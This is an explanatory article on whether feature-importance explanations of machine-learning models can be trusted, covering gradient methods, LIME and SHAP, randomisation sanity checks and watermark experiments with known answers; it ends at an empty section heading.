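# Reliability Problems of Feature-Importance Explanations

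## What does a feature-importance score claim to tell you?

Feature-importance methods are used to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. These models learn from examples, then make predictions from inputs with many parts, called features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of an email or the columns of a loan application. A feature-importance method gives each feature a number, called an importance score or attribution, which represents how much that feature mattered to one prediction. Together, the scores for that prediction form the explanation. For images, software usually draws the scores as colours over the picture, producing a heatmap, or saliency map.

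These explanations are local, meaning each one concerns a single prediction, not the whole model. They are also post hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules, but for many modern models nobody knows how to build such an equivalent.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with an imagined medical case. A model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what is known about flu, and then decide whether to act on the prediction.

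### Who uses the scores, and for what

The clearest examples of using importance scores come from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. The importance scores for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

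In other uses, a misleading explanation could do more harm. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list meeting regulatory requirements and revealing bias among the things people hope explanations will do. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a network that makes diagnoses from medical images and shows the doctor which part of the image led to its output. They also mention a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit data, where the exact number matters, not just the top label.

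*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Feature attribution was the most common class of method, at 70.6%. Respondents' goals included understanding patterns in data (58.8%), enhancing trust (58.8%) and debugging (52.9%), while only 8.8% named compliance with regulations. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are rough. Still, auditing seems to be more common as an argument for explanations than as these respondents' reason for computing them. More than half chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research backed it. Many users have therefore had little reason to examine what the formulas compute.

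### Scores from gradients

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x with n features, x₁ to xₙ. The output is one number, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default or an image network's score for the label "dog".

The simplest importance score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

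A single backward pass through a neural network computes this number for every pixel. Many heatmaps show only its absolute value, which hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

A slope is not a contribution, though. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next euro does far more good in the second investment. Suppose the investor has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second. Then the first supplies 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value produces these amounts, and the method is called gradient times input:

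scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores depend on the slope at one point, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both scores are zero, even though x produced the entire rise.

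Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by collecting slopes along a route. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each feature's slope on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

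IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. In the one-feature case, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

The choice of baseline matters more than the formula suggests. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in the real image always scores zero, whatever the network does with it, because its value matches the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a black image a natural baseline for object recognition because the network's output for it is close to zero. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

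Raw gradient heatmaps of images tend to look like speckle. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the input N times and averaging the results:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of noise from a normal distribution. Sarpong and Commey point out that, with enough draws, the average of the signed gradients is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. Averaging absolute values, which is also common, does not give that gradient.

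Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, produces crisper pictures by changing the backward pass itself. To compute an ordinary gradient, a computer sends a signal from the output back towards the pixels, and each ReLU blocks the signal if that unit was inactive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition. If r is the signal arriving at a ReLU from above, then

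signal passed down = r if the unit was active and r > 0, and otherwise 0

The values that reach the pixels are no longer the model's gradient. The rule also discards negative influence, so evidence against a label cannot show up. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes this drawback.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last such layer yields a feature map, a grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM first averages, over the Z positions of the grid, the gradient of the label's output with respect to map Aᵏ. That average is the map's weight, wₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

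wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The grid was 14 by 14 in two widely used networks of the time, and software stretches it to the size of the image. Grad-CAM heatmaps therefore typically show soft blobs, which can single out the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog but not the cat's whiskers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

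### Scores from questions put to the model

LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of a model. They feed it altered inputs and record the outputs.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, begins by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise: words for a text, patches of similar pixels for an image. It makes thousands of copies of the input with random parts switched off, deleting the words or greying out the patches, and obtains the model's output for each copy. Then it fits a simple linear model g to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the importance scores. Formally, LIME picks the g that minimises

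Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original grows, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of words or patches. The width σ decides how near counts as near. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that no one has spelled out what aspect of an explanation this setting should control.

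SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Imagine the features arriving one by one in random order. Each arrival changes v by some amount, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

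φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features arrive before i. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so an exact calculation is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the SHAP family. They observed that LIME, Shapley values and several other methods all produce an explanation of the same additive form, a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose version, runs a LIME-style regression but replaces LIME's weights with

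(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Under these weights, a regression over all the sets returns the Shapley values exactly. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets. TreeSHAP, a later variant, computes exact values quickly for models that consist of many decision trees, which are common for data in tables.

Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so someone has to define v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known features. Because that expectation is hard to estimate, they approximate it by treating the features as independent, keeping the known values and filling in the rest from other examples. For a loan applicant aged 22 who has spent one year with her employer, the software may measure the effect of her length of service by taking the value from a 60-year-old and running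 the model on a 22-year-old with 35 years of service. No such person exists, but the model's output for that input still enters the score.

Such an input is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the model was trained on or will process in use. LIME also creates off-distribution inputs, since real photographs do not contain flat grey patches in the shape of a dog's ear. The dimmed images on the path of Integrated Gradients may be off-distribution too. Training does little to constrain a model's behaviour on these inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that Shapley-style mixtures of input and baseline could produce artefacts in the scores.

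### One function, four explanations

A function with two features is enough to show how the methods differ. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2. Gradient times input therefore gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. Integrated Gradients instead averages each slope along the path (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the first feature gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the second gets 3 × 1 = 3. For the Shapley value, the features can be added in two orders. In each order, the first feature added contributes 0, because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 6. Each feature is added second in one of the two orders, so each gets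 an average of 3.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Change in output per unit of change in the feature, close to (2, 3) |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | That slope, scaled by the size of the feature |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | Share of the rise from 0 to 6 along a straight path |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 | Average change when the feature arrives, over both orders |

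All of these rows are correct. The gradient shows which feature to change slightly, and either of the last two rows gives a way to divide up the 6.

The agreement between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value is partly luck. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, compare the two methods on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, since changing either feature alone leaves the output at zero. They call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". The scores from a single method can also change with the baseline. For the product x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from (3,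 3) to (0, 6), because now only x₂ differs between baseline and input.

Sarpong and Commey build their taxonomy on this observation. They sort additive methods by five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which fixes what it means for a feature to be absent (SHAP);
- the reference, or baseline (Integrated Gradients);
- the path from the baseline to the input (Integrated Gradients and its variants);
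- the distribution of altered inputs, which fixes what counts as nearby (LIME);
- the conservation rule, which fixes how a method hands the output back through a network layer by layer without losing any of the total (two older methods, LRP and DeepLIFT).

They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the choices they made. On this view, it is correct for scores to shift with the baseline, and the fault lies with anyone who hides the baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to a loan applicant, who sees a ranked list of reasons and cannot know that another reasonable baseline would have reordered it.

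### Completeness, faithfulness and plausibility

In the table, the Integrated Gradients scores and the Shapley values each add up to 6, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the baseline is a set of examples, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on that set. Integrated Gradients has the property because adding up slope times distance over all features, at every step of the path, gives the total change in the output. Shapley values have it because, in each order of arrival, the successive changes add up to v of the full set minus v of the empty set. Gradient times input has it only for linear models, measured from a zero baseline, and LIME does not guarantee it.

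Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. For the product above, (6, 0) and (100, −94) also add up to 6. Designers therefore impose further conditions, or axioms, such as a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, or linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores).

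Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and the method highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect. The network may have learned that butterflies of this kind appear on leaves. If so, a heatmap confined to the butterfly would be less faithful, even though it would look better to a viewer who might take the highlighted leaf for a mistake.

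Plausibility is easy to judge by eye, but faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct scores for a large network, and an odd heatmap may come from an odd model or a bad method. Researchers have devised several tests of faithfulness, but these measure different things, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some and fail others. In their survey, 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

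### Three meanings of "important"

Much of the trouble with importance scores begins with the word "important", which people use in at least three senses.

A high feature-importance score can mean that the output would change if the feature changed. The gradient measures this effect only for tiny changes. For larger changes, the surest approach is to make the change and rerun the model. A high score can also mean that the feature is assigned a large share of the output, which is what Integrated Gradients and Shapley values compute. This share does not predict the effect of changing the feature. In the product example, x₂ has a share of 3, but raising x₂ from 3 to 4 adds 2 to the output, and setting it to zero removes all 6. Sarpong and Commey nonetheless found applied papers that interpret a score as the change in the prediction per unit of the feature.

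It can also mean that the feature carries information about the true answer, such as whether the patient has the flu or the borrower will default. The formulas above contain the model, the input and sometimes a baseline or background data, but not the true answer. A high score for "Posting" reflected one classifier and its training set, and was not evidence that atheists favour the word. Similarly, if a model ignores a symptom that every doctor would check, a faithful explanation would give that symptom a score near zero.

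Some versions of SHAP credit a feature for the information it carries, even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data and average zero. At the input (1, 1), filling in missing features independently of the known ones gives scores of (1, 0), which match what the model uses. However, this method queries the model on unequal pairs, which never occur in the data. Estimating missing features from the known ones keeps every query realistic, but then knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The scores become (½, ½), so half the credit goes to a feature the model ignores. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses age could draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

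A user can know exactly which question a method addresses and still form a false belief from its scores. Researchers have documented three ways this happens. The scores may have little to do with what the model does. Someone may be able to change the scores without changing the predictions, by adjusting the input or by building the model for that purpose. And people may read the scores as support for what they already believe, whatever the scores are.

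## Does the explanation change when the model changes, and only then?

A feature-importance score should depend on the model it describes. For the same input, models that work differently should get different explanations, and models that compute the same thing should get the same explanation. Researchers can check both requirements without knowing the correct scores.

### Scrambling the network

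A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from the same networks after replacing the weights with random numbers. A network with random weights can't distinguish a bird from a bus, so if its heatmap matches the trained network's, the heatmap is no use for debugging the trained network.

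Their largest test used Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomised the network in 17 steps, from the top layer, which produces the label, down to the layer that receives the pixels, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In a variant, they randomised each layer on its own.

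They compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which sorts each map's pixels by score and measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, which many heatmaps show.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the network's trained ones. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. In another test, on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained and random versions, so a radiologist would see the same apparent reasons from a network that had learned nothing about bones.

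For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Yet the absolute-value heatmaps of a junco, a small bird, still looked right after several more randomization steps, because the bird's outline remained visible.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained networks on them to more than 95% accuracy. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared heatmaps from a network trained this way with those from a network trained on the true labels. Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The Guided Backpropagation maps did change this time, but they still gave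 positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the digit's shape, though many scores changed sign. An analyst judging these maps by eye could plausibly accept them as legitimate, although the network had learned no real connection between images and labels.

### How a heatmap can look right without the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. When Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heatmaps, some were strikingly similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges also coincide with the features people expect a network to use. Someone who sees a bird's beak highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its beak, even though an edge detector would have highlighted it too.

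A very small network shows where the edges can come from. Suppose it slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Across a smooth stretch of sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The outline of the object can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

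Guided Backpropagation has a further peculiarity, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically. Take a network with one layer of random filters wᵢ, each connected to the output for some label by a random weight vᵢ. For one small patch y of the image, the map is proportional to

Σᵢ h(vᵢ) × wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

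The condition selects the filters that the patch activates. For the ordinary gradient, h(v) is just v, so about half of the active filters have a minus sign and the total is noise. Guided Backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so h(v) = max(v, 0) and every remaining filter has a plus sign. The patch activates only filters that point roughly towards y, so their sum is approximately a scaled copy of y. Around a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to make the copy accurate. Together, the copied patches form an image close to the original, whichever label the user asked about.

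In a trained network the recovery is only partial. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out, leaving the maps with clean backgrounds. The label still makes little difference to the Guided Backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images and computed gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps of each for two randomly chosen labels. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two Guided Backpropagation maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the widely used network VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map was practically the same for "busby" as for "panda".

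Explanations from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still look like the input image because both methods multiply by it. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers, the product still looked like the image.

Responding to the early version of that study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that this accounts for the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients, their own method. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero for any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two random lists of positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if the same half of their positions are zero in both. When they excluded the black pixels, the correlation between trained and random networks dropped to about 0.4, which is also what multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers produces. When they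 restored the signs of the scores, the correlation was zero.

Sundararajan and Taly's defence works for the scores themselves, and the final version of the study also reports signed scores. The defence doesn't work for the usual heatmap. As they noted, people look at the picture, and a picture of absolute values hides the sign, which is the part of the score that depends most on the model. Rescaling the colours for each image also hides the total score, which shrank towards zero as they randomised the network. They recommended showing positive and negative scores separately.

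### Objections to the randomisation tests

MNIST images contain only a digit. A heatmap that highlights the digit may be correct for the trained network, and a random network that responds to whatever is in the image may yield the same heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task therefore confounds the test, since the similarity between the heatmaps may not be evidence about the method.

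Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something a random one would not single out. Some images contained a digit and, often, an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Other images paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks the Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network and highlighted the right object. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, as the plain gradient does, and Yona and Greenfeld suspected that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

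These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is wholly independent of the model, but they are compatible with the account of Nie and colleagues. Trained filters determine which parts of the image are kept, and a network trained to recognise shapes may well filter out digits. The experiments don't help the radiologist, however, because if the trained and random networks give the same map of an X-ray, she learns almost nothing about the trained network from that map, whether the cause is the method or the task.

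Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a different kind of test reverses the ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with a blurred copy and measured how far the network's output fell. The output should fall quickly if a method has found the regions that matter. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

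One of their two explanations is noise. Two maps of random speckle have almost nothing in common, so a method that draws new speckle every time would get a nearly perfect score on the randomisation test. Raw gradient maps of deep networks are also noisy, which may account for some of their good result.

The other explanation is that randomisation leaves part of the original model in place. Scrambling from the top down keeps the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its outputs for the 1,000 labels stayed closely related to the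 original ones, so a faithful explanation should also have changed very little.

This second point is a good reason not to penalise a method for modest similarity after partial scrambling. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps survived the randomisation of every layer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has a weakness, because partly blurred images are off-distribution too. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights have some effect on the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

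Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) modifies gradient times input by comparing each pixel's scores across all labels. The method keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen label only if it is the highest of any label's, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. In a random network each label is equally likely to keep a pixel, so with ten labels about nine pixels in ten go blank. The map of a trained network keeps much more, because the correct label's output is well above the others. The change may well be an improvement, but the method passes mainly because random networks now give blank maps, which is not evidence that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones.

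### Randomisation tests in 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce new methods now routinely include the parameter test, and some new methods do badly on it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP and tests it on VGG-16. After the last three layers were randomised, the pixel rankings in its maps were almost the same as before, with a correlation of about 1.00. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reruns the layer-by-layer test on three networks, one of them a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the transformer, the basic version of the paper's own method kept a rank correlation of 0.454 after full randomisation, the highest of all the methods compared. The paper also tracks the backward calculation that produces each map. That calculation had changed about as much as it could, but the map had kept part of its structure, so the information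 about the model was lost in the last step, which turns the calculation into a map.

Whether an explanation passes this test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small transformer for medical images, compared the model's built-in explanations before and after full randomisation. The most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative values have high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they show.

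A map that looks like the output of an edge detector may still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps look like edge drawings, but on 100 ImageNet images, the regions it selected for the trained and the fully random network overlapped by just 4.2%. Judging maps by eye can therefore make a bad map seem faithful or a model-dependent one seem like edge detection.

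One revision of the test measures the change in an explanation's complexity instead of comparing maps. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses a version that randomises the whole network at once and divides the increase in complexity by the original complexity. A map that is already noisy has little room to become more complex, so a method should no longer score well just by producing noise.

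A clear failure on a particular model and task is still a strong reason not to use the method there, but a pass is weaker evidence in the method's favour. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. As the speckle example shows, scores can change with the model and still be wrong about it. To test whether the scores are right, researchers need a model whose important features they already know, such as one trained to rely on a watermark.

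### One model in two versions

Sundararajan and colleagues named the second requirement implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, a method should give them the same scores, even if they are built differently. LIME and SHAP meet this requirement, apart from random variation in sampling, because they use only the model's outputs. True gradients with respect to the input also meet it, because they depend on the function and not on how a computer calculates it.

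Guided Backpropagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For example, 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is the same function as ReLU(x), written with two units instead of one. At x = 1, the gradient of both is 1. In the two-unit version, the signals travelling back to the units are 2 and −1. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1 and returns a score of 2, compared with 1 for the one-unit version.

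Gradients with respect to a network's weights can change even when the function it computes does not. For example, multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out by ten changes the gradients for those weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines whether rewriting a network this way changes decisions based on such gradients, such as which weights to remove.

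Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, extended the requirement to cases where the data also change. For example, the model f(x) = 2x outputs 2 at x = 1. If someone records the feature as z = x + 10 instead and adjusts the model to match, the model becomes g(z) = 2z − 20 and the input becomes z = 11. Nothing of substance has changed, and the output is still 2.

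| | f(x) = 2x at x = 1 | g(z) = 2z − 20 at z = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 22 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved with the data | 2 | 2 |

Gradient times input multiplies the same slope by 1 in one case and by 11 in the other. The same thing happens if two models always give the same output for the same temperature, but one takes it in degrees Celsius and the other in kelvins. At 20 °C, the score is almost fifteen times as large for the model that uses kelvins.

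Each unit in a neural network's first layer computes w · x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. If every input grows by a fixed amount m, changing the bias to b − w · m cancels the shift, and everything above that layer stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.3% accuracy on pixels that ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They adjusted its first-layer biases to make an equivalent network for pixels running from −1 to 0. The two networks had identical gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps, so Guided Backpropagation passes this test despite failing the earlier ones. Gradient times input gave different maps, and so did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

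One could object that the second baseline was a poor choice. Zero stands for white in the twin network, so the two explanations compare the digit with different reference images. The score of 22 in the table is correct, since g(11) − g(0) = 2 − (−20) = 22, but it is measured from an odd baseline, because z = 0 corresponds to x = −10 on the original scale. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for both networks, Integrated Gradients gave identical maps. This always happens if the baseline shifts by exactly the same amount as the data, because the distance from baseline to input and the slopes along the way stay the same. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, so its scores still depend on the units.

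The repair depends on knowing what the shift was. Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this with a non-uniform shift. They calculated a fixed pattern from a hand-drawn cat, added it to every image weakly enough for the digit to stay visible, and adjusted the model's biases so that its predictions stayed the same. A cat then appeared in the explanation of a handwritten digit, both with gradient times input and with Integrated Gradients using either a zero or a uniform black baseline. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected.

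The result is a smaller problem for Integrated Gradients than it first appears, if the person computing the scores knows how the data were prepared and picks the baseline accordingly. Anyone would notice a cat on top of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how anyone would catch the same distortion in an audio or language model, where the explanation may not look odd.

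## Do the scores find the right features when the answer is known?

Nobody knows which features an ordinary trained network uses, so researchers test explanations on cases where the answer is known. They may add a feature to the data and train a model that has to rely on it, or choose a model simple enough that they can work out by hand which features it uses.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the label. The third had no watermarks.

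They trained networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100. AUROC is the probability that a network rates a random dog as more likely to be a dog than a random cat. Guessing gives 50.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
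| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark. They did best when it was a clue and lost 13 points when it stopped being one.

Clark and colleagues then explained each network's predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP), Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and two variants of LRP. For each heatmap they calculated

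relative importance = average |score| of the watermark's pixels / average |score| of all pixels

If the scores reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio would have been much higher for the networks that used the watermark as a clue. With Integrated Gradients, it was 1.8 to 1.9 for those networks and 1.6 to 1.7 for the ones trained with the watermark on half of each class. It was highest, at 2.3 to 2.4, for the networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave 1.6 to 1.8. In images without the watermark, the same patch got about the average score for every group.

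The researchers summarised this with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a factor explains. Whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or irrelevant in training explained 2% or 3%. Training explained more of the variation (8% to 31%) when they included the networks that had never seen a watermark, but this was because those networks' heatmaps highlighted the watermark most.

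In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images, darkening half of 15,000 animal pictures and brightening half of 15,000 vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 96.8, but only 64.3 when brightness no longer went with the label. The researchers stored each picture as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the importance went to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter test images and less in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. Deconvolution, the fifth, did better here, giving lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the networks that had learned to use it.

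These results cast doubt on a standard example of an explanation exposing a model's shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain a classifier that told horses from cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The classifier may well have used the watermark, but Clark and colleagues' experiment suggests that LRP would probably have highlighted it even if the classifier had not used it.

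Part of the effect comes from the choice of baseline. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the networks performed about as well as before. Yet adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its pixels under Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, and under Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the distance from a baseline, here zero, and reversing the coding moves a pale watermark from far from zero to close to it. A different baseline might therefore have given different results, although the researchers used the software's default settings, as many users do.

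### Did the networks ignore the watermark?

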